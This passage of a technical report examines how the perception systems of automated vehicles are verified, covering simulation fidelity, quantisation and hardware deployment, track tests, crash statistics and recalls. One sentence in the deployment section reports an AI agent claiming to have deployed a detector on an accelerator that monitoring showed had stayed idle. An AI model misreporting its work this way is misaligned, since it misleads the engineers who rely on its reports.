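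Published comparisons rarely report the number needed for the limit. Lindström and colleagues' mAP and detection agreement both combine objects missed only in reality with those missed only in simulation. A developer who has the paired images could count the two separately with little extra work.

Developers also need a new set of pairs for the final comparison. If they adjust the simulator until it agrees with reality on 500 pairs, it will agree better on those pairs than on others, just as a detector does better on its training images.

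### Dangerous scenes without real pairs

Testers need simulation most for scenes that are too rare or too dangerous to record, so they have no real recordings of those scenes to compare with the simulated ones. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) reports that no data set of real scenes matches its synthetic scenes closely enough for a full comparison. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that measuring rare, extreme results is critical but outside the focus of their method.

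Testers can often record a dangerous scene safely, because the image of a child ten metres ahead is much the same whether the car is about to hit the child or is parked. They can stage the scene with a dummy or a stationary car, recreate it in the simulator and compare the two. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023), which inserts virtual obstacles into the camera images of a real car, made a similar comparison between a real obstacle and its virtual copy, placed at the same position in otherwise identical runs. It compared the images, the output of the vision software and the braking, and found a small difference overall, with a slight discrepancy in the car's path. Staged scenes still lack some effects of speed, such as motion blur and vibration, and a dummy does not look exactly like a child.

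Testers can also check the simulator one factor at a time. For example, they may have pairs with fog and pairs with children, but none with a child in fog. If disagreements are rare in both sets, the simulator may be accurate for the combination too. This inference fails if the errors interact, for example when simulated fog looks right on large objects but wrong on small ones.

A third possibility is to compare trends. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* gradually covered cars in real and synthetic images and compared how the detector's results changed. If a simulator reproduces the effect of covering 20%, 40% and 60% of a car, testers have some reason to trust its results at 80%. But the paper compared side views of only two cars, and the method works only for properties that testers can vary in real images.

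*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) simulates a rare condition in which lane-detection software may mistake shadows, marks and other patterns for lane markings. When networks were trained on simulated data and tested on real data, or the reverse, the F1 score fell by only 2% to 5%. The paper still warns that the simulated patterns may differ from real ones in texture, scale and lighting. The real data came from three general collections of road images, so the result is stronger evidence that the simulated roads are realistic than that the simulated patterns are.

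Where simulated scenes have no real pairs for comparison, an assessor can assume that the detector misses every encounter. If such scenes make up 0.5% of encounters, the limit of 4.4% in the stop-sign example rises to 4.9%, which still meets an average requirement of 5%. This assumption does not help with a requirement about the rare scenes themselves, such as finding 95% of children on unlit roads, because it sets the miss rate there at 100%.

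For such requirements, simulated failures are more useful than simulated successes. If a detector misses a child in a simulated scene, developers can recreate the scene physically and check whether the detector fails there too. But finding the child in a thousand simulated scenes puts almost no limit on the real miss rate if nobody has compared scenes of that kind with reality.

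## Whether the detector behaves the same on the computer used in service

A detector can pass every image test on the developers' workstation and still miss objects when it runs in the vehicle, on a smaller computer with different software. Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example includes such a change, the move to TensorFlow Lite, but gives no results for it. Recent experiments on other vision models show that the effects can be large.

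### From the workstation to the vehicle

Developers may change a network in several ways between the last workstation test and the first drive:

- They convert it from the software used for training, such as PyTorch, to the software on the vehicle's computer.
- They run a compiler, which turns it into instructions for a particular processor. The compiler may merge calculations or change their order, which slightly alters the rounding.
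- They reduce the precision of its numbers, a step called quantisation. Training normally uses 32-bit numbers, while the vehicle's computer may use 16-bit numbers or 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values.
- They prune it, removing the parts that contribute least to its output.

The vehicle's software may also decode the camera images, resize them or process their colours differently.

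Rounding alone can remove a detection. Suppose the 256 values of an 8-bit number are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 0.004 apart. The values nearest SMIRK's confidence threshold of 0.448 are 0.447 and 0.451. A pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.4485 passes the threshold on the workstation, but the vehicle's computer rounds the score to 0.447 and discards the detection. In practice, rounding occurs in every layer of the network, and the differences can grow from one layer to the next. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) traced such a growing difference in an image that one software framework classified as "0" and another as "8".

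Quantisation can remove every detection. Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *CucumberVision at the Edge*, quantised a detector that stores box coordinates of up to 640 and confidences of up to 1 in the same block of numbers. All the numbers in a block share one step size, which was 7.71, so a confidence of 0.85 became zero. No other step size would have worked, because 0.85 rounds to zero unless the step is 1.7 or less, and the 255 available steps reach 640 only if each is at least 2.5. The detector worked again once the researchers left its final part unquantised.

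### How many outputs change

Any accuracy test would expose a conversion that leaves the detector finding nothing, but one that improves some outputs and worsens others is harder to notice. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers with four common software tools and compared their decisions with those of the original networks on 7,854 images. Conversions that kept full 32-bit precision changed no decisions. Many of the 8-bit conversions ruined the accuracy, and the four that kept it within one percentage point of the original still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions.

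One of these four changed about 320 decisions. It corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, and the rest of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Accuracy dropped by only 0.15 percentage points. If a stop-sign detector changed in the same way, its recall would hardly change, but it would miss 114 signs it had found in earlier tests.

Even the same 8-bit file can give different results on different processors. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit classifier on several processors and compared their decisions on 1,000 images. Two processors that used the same code for integer arithmetic agreed on every image. All the other pairs disagreed on 35 to 42 images. The 32-bit version gave identical decisions on every pair tested. In a vehicle where two different computers check each other, the two may therefore disagree even when neither is faulty.

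*PanoDent-KD* (2026) provides similar evidence for an object detector that finds dental problems in X-rays. The study counted correct detections, misses and false detections for each of five classes in each of 2,000 images. It then checked how many of these 10,000 sets of counts changed at each step of moving the detector to a small Jetson computer.

| Change | Model | Outputs changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
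| Conversion at 32-bit precision | classifiers | 0% | Rane |
| 16-bit compilation | classifiers | up to 0.33% | Rane |
| 8-bit conversion that preserved accuracy | classifiers | 2.4–4.1% | Rane |
| Same 8-bit file, different integer code | classifier | 3.5–4.2% | Shin |
| Different evaluation program, same desktop | detector | 2.41% | *PanoDent-KD* |
| Desktop to Jetson, both with PyTorch | detector | 1.31% | *PanoDent-KD* |
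| 16-bit compilation on the Jetson | detector | 0.32% | *PanoDent-KD* |

For the X-ray detector, the compilation that reduced numerical precision caused the fewest changes. Switching between two programs on the same desktop caused the most, but it changed the average F1 score by less than 0.001. More detections may have changed than were counted, because the counts stay the same if the detector loses one object and gains another of the same class in the same image.

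Pruning can also leave a detector's average score intact. In *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025), removing 65% of one detector's parameters raised its mAP on a driving data set by 0.6%. This gain does not show whether the pruned detector still found all the pedestrians that the original found.

### Calibration, image preparation and faults

Developers choose the step sizes for an 8-bit network by running it on a sample of images and recording the range of its internal numbers, a process called calibration. When Rane repeated one conversion with a different sample of 256 images, the two 8-bit versions disagreed on 3.4% of decisions, almost as often as either disagreed with the original network.

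The calibration method can matter even more. Shin quantised DETR, a detector for everyday objects, using the smallest and largest values in the sample to set each range. Its mAP dropped from 42.1% to 24.0%, and its score for small objects, which would include distant pedestrians, dropped by at least 77%. In a related comparison, Shin attributes a much smaller loss to a method based on moving averages. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) reports the opposite for a person detector, whose average precision fell only from 0.702 to 0.694 with the smallest and largest values, but to 0.361 with moving averages. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of their chosen method on their own detector.

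Changes outside the network can affect results more than quantisation does. In one of Shin's experiments, resizing and cropping the images differently lowered accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times as much as quantisation did. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) ran the same photographs through a classifier on five phones and found that two gave different results from the other three. The likely cause was image decoding, since the decoded images themselves differed. Rane's experiment could not have revealed such a problem, because every tool received images that had already been decoded and resized.

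Some failures are software faults. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) attributes a drop of 3.24 percentage points in mAP to an image-warping operation that ran without an error message but gave wrong values. In Shin's most extreme case, a Qualcomm processor ignored the step sizes stored in a classifier's file. The classifier compiled and ran normally, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%.

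### Back-to-back testing

In a back-to-back test, developers give both computers the same images and compare the outputs. They should first run each image twice on the same computer to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an operation that produced three different outputs in 10,000 runs on identical input. If the two computers' outputs differ, changing one thing at a time, as *AIPC* (2026) requires, helps developers find the cause.

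Developers with labelled verification data can also rerun all of it on the vehicle's computer and score the results. The back-to-back comparison also shows which individual detections changed, and it works on unlabelled recordings because people only need to examine the images on which the two computers disagree.

The safety requirement determines how much disagreement is acceptable. As in the comparison of a simulator with the real road, the miss rate on the vehicle's computer is at most the miss rate on the workstation plus the rate of new misses, meaning objects that the detector misses only on the vehicle's computer.

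Suppose the vehicle needs a miss rate of at most 5%, and the workstation tests have established an upper limit of 4%. New misses on the vehicle's computer may then add at most one percentage point. For 95% confidence in the total, 97.5% confidence in each of the two limits is enough. The limit on new misses then requires 368 independent encounters without a new miss, or 10,000 with no more than about 80. The developers should also check whether the new misses share a cause, because 80 misses of the same kind of sign would be a serious weakness.

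The developers can derive a limit on the difference between confidence scores from the same allowance. If the scores never differ by more than 0.01 and the threshold is 0.50, only objects that scored between 0.50 and 0.51 on the workstation can fall below the threshold on the computer used in service. The developers can count these objects and check that the number is within the allowance. They still need to compare the final boxes, because many detectors discard overlapping boxes, and a tiny difference in score can determine which one remains.

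The allowed difference between the two computers' boxes depends on how the vehicle uses them. *PanoDent-KD* counts two boxes as matching if their overlap score is at least 0.90. That is too lax for a vehicle that judges distance from a sign's apparent size. If the second computer makes the box around a 13-pixel sign 80 metres away one pixel narrower, the overlap score is still 0.92, but the estimated distance grows by almost 7 metres. To keep the error within the 1.2 metres allowed in the stop-sign example, the width may change by only about 0.2 pixels, even with no other errors.

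### Which images to compare

Detections close to the threshold are the most likely to change. Rane selected the 200 training images on which the original classifier came closest to choosing a different class. These images exposed all 40 conversions that had changed at least 0.5% of decisions in the main test, while 200 random images exposed 38. One conversion changed 51 decisions on the selected images and 10 on the random ones.

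For a detector, the equivalent images would contain objects with confidence scores just above or below the threshold. Developers should add images with fog, noise and blur, since small differences in the calculation may matter more when an object is already hard to detect. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) treats this as a significant concern for quantised detectors. Developers also need a random sample of images to estimate how often the detector's output will change in service.

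Very small samples are useful only for finding gross faults. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) compared driver-monitoring networks on 16 images and required that the class not change on any of them. If the images were a random sample, passing this check would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 17% of decisions change. The paper says that the check does not establish equal accuracy on the full test set.

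### Delay, dropped frames and heat

A correct detection is of little use if it comes too late. When Kaur and colleagues switched a Jetson from its 15-watt to its 7-watt mode, the measurements stayed identical, but detection took 1.49 times as long. A test on stored images would have shown no loss of performance, because each image remains available until the computer is ready to process it.

If the computer slows down, the detector may not keep up with the camera. Suppose the camera records 30 images a second, one every 33 milliseconds, and the detector normally needs 25 milliseconds for each. If the computer slows by the same factor of 1.49, the detector needs about 37 milliseconds per image. If the software skips the images it cannot process, it loses about one in ten. A detector that finds signs in 97% of stored images would then find them in only 87% of camera images and fail the 95%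 requirement. If the software queues the images, the delay keeps growing. After 10 seconds, the detector would be processing images more than a second old, and a car at 30 mph would have travelled about 14 metres during that delay.

The detector's calculations may be a minor part of the delay. On one accelerator that Shin tested, a YOLO detector took 9 milliseconds to process an image and almost 22 to transfer the results to the main processor. Quantisation can also slow a network down. It made one network 1.76 times slower on a desktop processor that lacked suitable instructions for 8-bit arithmetic. The software may also leave the accelerator unused. In *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026), an AI agent reported that it had successfully deployed a detector on an accelerator, but monitoring tools showed that the accelerator had been idle throughout.

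Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a vehicle control loop whose worst-case execution time must stay within its limit in every scenario. Average delays cannot show that it does. *PanoDent-KD* reports a median of 77 milliseconds over 1,500 runs and a 95th percentile of 81 milliseconds, so about 75 runs took longer than that. Even if none of 1,500 independent runs exceeded the limit, up to 0.2% of runs in service might, or about one every 17 seconds at 30 images a second. Slow runs also tend to cluster, for example when the processor is hot or another program is busy.

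Processors slow down when they get too hot, so testers need to run them until the temperature stops rising. Kaur and colleagues ran a Raspberry Pi for 30 minutes in a room at 21 °C. The processor reached 53 °C, well below its limit of 80 °C, and the detection time varied by only 1.1%. If the processor always stayed 32 degrees warmer than the surrounding air, it would reach its limit when the air was at 48 °C, which is possible inside a car parked in the sun.

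### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the vehicle's real computer receives recorded or simulated camera signals while it runs its normal software. Hawkins and colleagues recommend testing the integrated system on the actual target platform or with hardware in the loop wherever possible. The hardware-in-the-loop method lets testers try dangerous scenes on the real processor, with its other tasks and delays. The simulation has to run in real time, because if it pauses while the detector calculates, a slow detector appears to respond instantly.

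Recordings contain real camera images, so testers can use them to check detections and timing. To check the vehicle's response, they need simulated signals that change as it brakes and steers.

The test leaves out every part of the system before the point where testers inject the signal. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) explains that a vision model receives the combined result of the optics, sensor timing, image processing, data transfer and preparation of the image. If testers inject the signal after the lens and sensor, they test dirt on the lens, glare, loss of focus, vibration and sensor noise only as far as the recording or simulation reproduces them. If they place finished images directly in the computer's memory, they also bypass the camera's image processor and the camera's connection to the computer.

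When a car leaves a tunnel, the camera's automatic exposure needs a moment to adjust to daylight, and the detector may receive several overexposed images. A recording contains the exposure adjustments of the camera that made it, and a simulator may not simulate them at all. Tests with the vehicle's own camera are therefore still necessary, if only on a limited set of scenes.

### What to repeat after an update

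Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update of the learned component. How much developers can reuse from earlier results depends on what has changed.

| Change | Earlier image results | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained or pruned network | Not sufficient for the new network | Full verification, timing and system tests |
| New conversion, precision or calibration | Reusable with an allowance for new misses | Back-to-back and timing tests, and system tests if detections or delays change |
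| New processor, driver or runtime software | Reusable if outputs are identical, otherwise with an allowance | Back-to-back and timing tests, and system tests if detections or delays change |
| New camera, lens or image processing | Valid only for the old images | Image tests with the new camera, timing and system tests |

Rebuilding an 8-bit network with new calibration images belongs in the second row, even though the trained network has not changed. Shin recommends validating the 8-bit version again for a new processor.

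Identical outputs on a test set are strong evidence, but not proof, that all outputs will be identical. The developers still need enough images to put a useful upper bound on the rate of new misses. They should also compare each update with the fully verified version, not only with the previous update. If each of five updates adds 0.2 percentage points of new misses, each looks harmless compared with the previous version, but together the updates use up the allowance of one percentage point.

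## Track tests and the record of deployed vehicles

Track tests of a production car use the car's own lens, camera, computer, software and brakes. The test platform is therefore the operational platform, and the AMLAS claim about the platform needs little further argument. The test cases are the weak point. A typical study covers only one or two scenarios, because each run needs a crew, a robot and a closed road, and it uses a dummy instead of a real pedestrian.

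### A track procedure step by step

The US motoring organisation AAA tested four production cars at an airfield in California. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes the procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it:

1. The driver approaches at a steady 40 km/h on straight, dry asphalt. At night the car uses low beams, and there is no street lighting.
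2. A flat, self-propelled platform carries an adult dummy with moving limbs across the road at 5 km/h. It times the crossing so that the middle of the car's bumper would hit the dummy if nothing intervened.
3. If the car gives a collision warning, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second but does not brake or steer. A sensor on the brake pedal confirms this.
4. Instruments record the distance to the dummy at the warning and at the start of automatic braking, then either the smallest gap or the impact speed.
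5. The testers repeat any run in which the car's speed is off by more than 1.6 km/h or the dummy strays more than 10 centimetres from its path. Each car completes at least five valid runs in each condition.

The tight tolerances make the runs comparable, but they also remove much of the variation that a detector encounters on the road. The permitted range of speeds is still wide enough to affect a close result. A car braking at 1 g needs about half a metre more to stop from 41.6 km/h than from 40 km/h.

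### The US rule for new cars

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted in May 2024, is more demanding. It requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

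In the pedestrian tests, a dummy crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it ahead of the car. The highest test speeds range from 50 to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario. The night tests cover low beams and high beams separately, with almost no other light. In one scenario, run only in daylight, a child dummy steps out from behind parked cars. Two further tests check whether the car brakes falsely when it drives over a steel plate in the road or between parked vehicles.

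The car fails a pedestrian test if it touches the dummy even once, because the rule has no allowance such as four successes in five. A car that avoids the dummy in 90% of runs has only a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without contact. But one successful run is very weak evidence that the car will succeed again. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so most of the evidence has to come from tests they run beyond those in the rule.

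Test procedures can also contain mistakes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (November 2024) corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian scenario.

Large manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking rule by 1 September 2029, but NHTSA has proposed postponing the deadline to 1 September 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA's press release of 24 November 2026, attributes the proposal to preliminary tests in which cars from the 2025 model year had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal, open to comment for 60 days after publication. NHTSA also wants to clarify the speed tolerances and is asking for data on false braking. An industry lawsuit against the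 rule has been on hold since February 2025.

*NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore to sell, some vehicles by 2029. AAA's results do not show whether that concern is justified, because its cars approached at only 40 km/h. At 60 km/h, a car needs 2.25 times as much distance to stop, so the detector has to find the pedestrian much farther away.

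### Tests at night and with high-visibility clothing

AAA repeated its procedure with the dummy wearing a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those US road workers and emergency crews wear. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
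| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All cars | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The night results are clearly better than those from 2019, when AAA tested earlier versions of the same four models and none of them gave a warning or braked in 16 night runs. But the improvement is uneven. The Camry avoided the dummy every time, while the Malibu did so only once when the dummy wore ordinary clothing.

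High-visibility clothing slightly raised the total at night, but the Accord did worse with it. The Accord responded to the dummy in three of five runs with ordinary clothing. In all five runs with high-visibility clothing, it gave no warning and hit the dummy at full speed. This difference could be due to chance. If clothing made no difference and the Accord responded in three of the ten runs, all three responses would be in the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve.

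Another experiment makes luck a less likely explanation. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. The cars approached a crossing dummy at 40 km/h under three levels of street lighting, with the dummy dressed in one of four outfits. One outfit had reflective strips on the limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a person's movements. The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

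| Car | Street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
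| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its trials and the CX-5 in 88%, while the Forester hit it in only one of 53. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all for the dummy with reflective strips. In the dark, the CX-5 did better when the dummy wore the reflective jacket than when it wore black clothing, but at 20 lux it did worse. Finding this reversal required varying both the clothing and the light.

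The results also cast doubt on the standard test, in which IIHS had earlier given the CR-V its second-highest rating, "advanced", for avoiding pedestrians at night. The dummies in that test wore black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey suggest that fixed requirements for dummies may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for them. A published procedure has the same weakness as verification data that developers have already seen. Changing the dummies' clothes is an easy way to create new test cases.

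Kidd and Spivey ran few trials. They planned up to three per condition and stopped early when a car responded consistently, so the 167 trials amount to about two for each combination of car and condition. They did no significance tests. The zeros are convincing because they recur across lighting levels and scenarios, but a difference such as 95% against 62% may not mean that the CR-V works worse in brighter light. The reflective strips were on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on orange or yellow. AAA's tests addressed that gap for one class of work clothing, but with different cars.

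Even the Camry's record of no hits in 20 runs is limited evidence. If the runs were all alike, they would show with 95% confidence only that the car hits the dummy in less than about 14% of such runs.

### What the car's behaviour reveals about the detector

A track test shows whether the car warned, braked or hit the dummy, but not what its detector reported in each frame. The warning is the most useful clue, because the car must have detected something by then.

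The moment a car brakes can be a misleading measure of when it detected the dummy. In AAA's night tests, the Tesla warned on average 2.26 seconds before the expected collision but braked only 0.38 seconds before it. The Camry warned slightly later, at 2.03 seconds, but braked much earlier, at 1.23 seconds. An observer who timed only the braking would conclude that the Tesla had detected the dummy later than the Camry.

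In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Tesla warned in all five runs but never applied emergency braking. It hit the dummy twice, at about 26 km/h. AAA says the Tesla did not apply emergency braking because regenerative braking, which starts when the driver releases the accelerator, was enough to avoid an impact. That cannot explain the two collisions, and regenerative braking did not stop the car in the other three runs either. At the measured deceleration of 0.2 g, a car needs more than 31 metres to stop from 40 km/h, and the earliest warning came at 27 metres. In those three runs, the dummy must have walked clear of the car, with 14 to 22 centimetres to spare.

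The Tesla's detector therefore found an obstacle in time in all five runs. It may then have lost the dummy, or the software may have decided not to brake. Only the car's internal records could show which happened.

When a car gives no warning, comparing its results under different conditions can narrow down the cause. The Accord stopped for the dummy in all ten daytime runs, so its brakes worked and its software could respond to a crossing pedestrian. The failures at night must involve something that depends on light, such as the headlights, the camera's exposure, the detector or the rules for combining sensors. Headlights alone can change the result, since the CR-V reduced its speed by 40% with high beams for a dummy in black on an unlit road but did not slow down with low beams.

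Two of the three cars Kidd and Spivey tested also had radar, so at least one of the two that ignored the reflective strips had it. Reflective cloth should have little effect on radar, so that car's software probably requires the camera to confirm a pedestrian before braking, as SMIRK does. The test result is the same whether the detector missed the person or another check rejected the detection, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did with the construction worker.

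### Crashes with and without automatic braking

Crash records include the pedestrians, weather and clothing that a track test leaves out. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) used police-reported crashes to compare cars of the same models with and without pedestrian braking, which was optional. Comparing cars of the same model avoids mistaking differences between models for an effect of the braking system.

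She compared cars with and without the system in two ways. First, she divided the number of pedestrian crashes by the number of years the cars were insured. Second, she used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which divides the number of pedestrian crashes by the number of crashes the system could not have influenced, such as being hit from behind. Suppose cars without the system have 100 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it have 73. The system is then associated with a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes. If the equipped cars were driven more, both kinds of crash would increase and the ratio would stay the same.

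IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that cars with these systems had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 30% fewer that caused injuries, than cars without them. The reduction was about a third in daylight or under street lights, but there was no difference at night on roads without street lights.

That last result matters more than the average suggests, because over a third of US pedestrian deaths occur in the dark on unlit roads. If a system prevented a third of deaths in better light but none in those conditions, it would prevent only about a fifth of all pedestrian deaths.

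Neither method removes every bias. Drivers who pay for a safety option may be more careful, and the same option package may include better headlights. Crashes in which the vehicle is hit from behind are also an imperfect control. If automatic braking causes more of them, the denominator grows and the system appears to prevent more pedestrian crashes than it does. These biases don't easily explain why the benefit disappears in the dark, since careful drivers and good headlights should help there too.

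The track tests agree with the crash records. Cicchino's cars came from model years up to 2020, and the 2019 cars AAA tested gave the dummy no protection at night. Agreement between two such different methods is much stronger evidence than either alone. Newer cars do better on the track at night, but confirming this in crash records will take years, because enough of these cars must first be on the road and crash.

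A system may reduce pedestrian crashes by only 27% even if its detector misses far fewer than 73% of pedestrians. Drivers avoid nearly all pedestrians without help, and the remaining crashes come disproportionately from difficult situations. Suppose drivers would hit 100 pedestrians in a million encounters, and 70 of these crashes would happen in the 5% of encounters where the detector fails. The system can then prevent at most 30 crashes, although its detector finds 95% of pedestrians. Even when the detector finds the pedestrian, the car may be turning or travelling too fast for braking to help.

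### The Tempe crash

Official investigators can obtain internal records that outside testers lack. On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres. But the software kept changing how it classified her, and never classified her as a pedestrian. With each change, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect her steady movement into the car's path.

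The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and then took no action for a second. Uber had added this delay to avoid harsh braking for false alarms and relied on the human operator to intervene, but the operator had been looking at a phone. The car's maker, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but it was switched off while Uber's software was driving.

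The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. In AMLAS terms, the earliest failure was in the requirements, because the software's design did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Test cases derived from those requirements would have the same gap, so good results on them would not show whether the system could handle a pedestrian like Herzberg. The system's changing classification of her was a perception failure, but it was fatal only in combination with the lost tracking history, the delay and the inattentive operator. The platform claim was not the problem, since the sensors and software that detected her were the same ones driving the car.

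The delay also shows how one kind of error can lead to another. Uber's software produced so many false alarms that its developers suppressed the response to real hazards. A safety case that reported only the share of pedestrians detected would not have shown this problem.

### Recalls and complaints

In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 driverless cars because their software could make them drive into gates, chains and similar barriers. The company had identified 16 such collisions, none of which caused injuries, and had already updated the software. The collisions show that the test cases had not covered barriers adequately. The detector may not have been at fault, though, because a car can also hit a chain that it detected but treated as harmless.

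An earlier Waymo recall is an example of the second kind. In May 2024, one of its cars drove into a utility pole in an alley in Phoenix. The software had detected the pole but given it a low damage score, an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. Waymo recalled 672 cars to correct this and improve their maps. An image test would have counted the pole as a correct detection. The failed claim was about the whole vehicle's behaviour, and retraining the detector would not have helped.

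False braking is harder to investigate because it often leaves no damage. Land Line reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in their lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026, so nobody has established which claim failed. Truck drivers commenting on a proposed braking rule described false activations caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a bend. Braking for a shadow would suggest a false detection, but a truck that brakes for a guardrail may have detected it correctly and misjudged its own path around the bend.

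### Missed objects that nobody records

Developers can monitor far more encounters in service than on a track, but no one labels the objects that the car passes. They need some other way to find out what the detector missed.

Developers can sometimes use a later image to label earlier ones. If a car first detects a stop sign at 30 metres, the software can calculate where the sign was in the earlier images and count the frames in which the detector missed it. This finds late detections, but not signs that the detector never found. Reports from other cars can reveal some of those. If 19 cars report a sign at a junction and the twentieth does not, developers can check the twentieth car's images of that junction. If the whole fleet misses a sign, this comparison won't reveal it, but a map that includes the sign can.

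Developers can check a camera's pedestrian detector against another sensor, such as radar. Suppose 12,000 pedestrians cross in front of a fleet, and the radar registers 10,000 of them. If the detector finds 9,700 of those, its recall appears to be 97%. But the 2,000 pedestrians the radar missed may also be harder for the camera to detect. If the detector finds only 1,500 of them, its true recall is 11,200 ÷ 12,000, or about 93%. To measure this error, people would have to label a random sample of recordings, including many in which neither sensor reported anything.

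Complaints and crash reports have stronger biases. A driver who feels the car brake for nothing is likely to remember it, but one who brakes for a pedestrian may never learn that the detector missed the pedestrian. Police reports leave out most near misses and many minor collisions. Sweden's accident database misses fewer collisions because it combines police reports with reports from emergency hospitals. The 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks can't be turned into a rate without the distance driven and the share of drivers who complain.

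Incomplete records are more useful for refuting a claim than for confirming it. Suppose a safety case claims at most 1 miss in 10,000 encounters. At exactly that rate, a fleet would have about 5 misses in 50,000 independent encounters, and the chance of 12 or more would be only about 0.5%. If the developers record 12 genuine misses, the claim is almost certainly wrong, and any unrecorded misses would strengthen the evidence against it.

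A record that shows no misses is much weaker evidence. About 30,000 encounters without a recorded miss would normally support the claim, but if the monitoring catches only one miss in four, they support only a limit of 4 misses in 10,000 encounters. Developers therefore have to measure what fraction of misses their monitoring catches before they use it to confirm a test result. They could do this by hiding known misses among the recordings and counting how many the monitoring finds.

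### Software updates and the field record

Software updates interrupt the record of a deployed fleet. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million kilometres a month, and the developers want to show with 95% confidence that a certain kind of collision occurs less than once in 100 million kilometres. They need about 300 million kilometres without such a collision, which takes 30 months. If they replace the software every month, each version drives only 10 million kilometres. They can combine the results of several versions only if they can justify assuming that each new version is no worse than the last, and back-to-back tests on recorded images support that assumption only for the kinds of scene in the recordings.

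Changes in use can also look like changes in the detector. If a company begins night service in the same month as an update, the miss rate may rise even if the new software is better. Comparing the two versions separately by day and by night would show the improvement, provided the old version had also driven at night.

Developers can avoid both problems by running the new version in the background while the old one controls the car. Both versions then process the same camera images, and people need to examine only the objects on which the versions disagree. The comparison does not reveal objects that both versions miss and, like a test on recorded images, cannot show how the car would behave if the new version controlled it.

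## What standards and regulators accept as proof that tests and platforms are adequate

Before a manufacturer can sell a driverless car in Europe, an approval authority has to accept its evidence, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own cars. Either way, someone must decide whether the test cases were sufficient and the test platform trustworthy. Most of the relevant documents prescribe how to justify that decision but leave the manufacturer to set the acceptance limit.

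### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazards, developers identify the "triggering conditions" that expose a weakness and test the system under those conditions. Hoss and colleagues found that the standard's 2019 predecessor listed examples of what to check in perception tests but did not specify how to carry out those tests.

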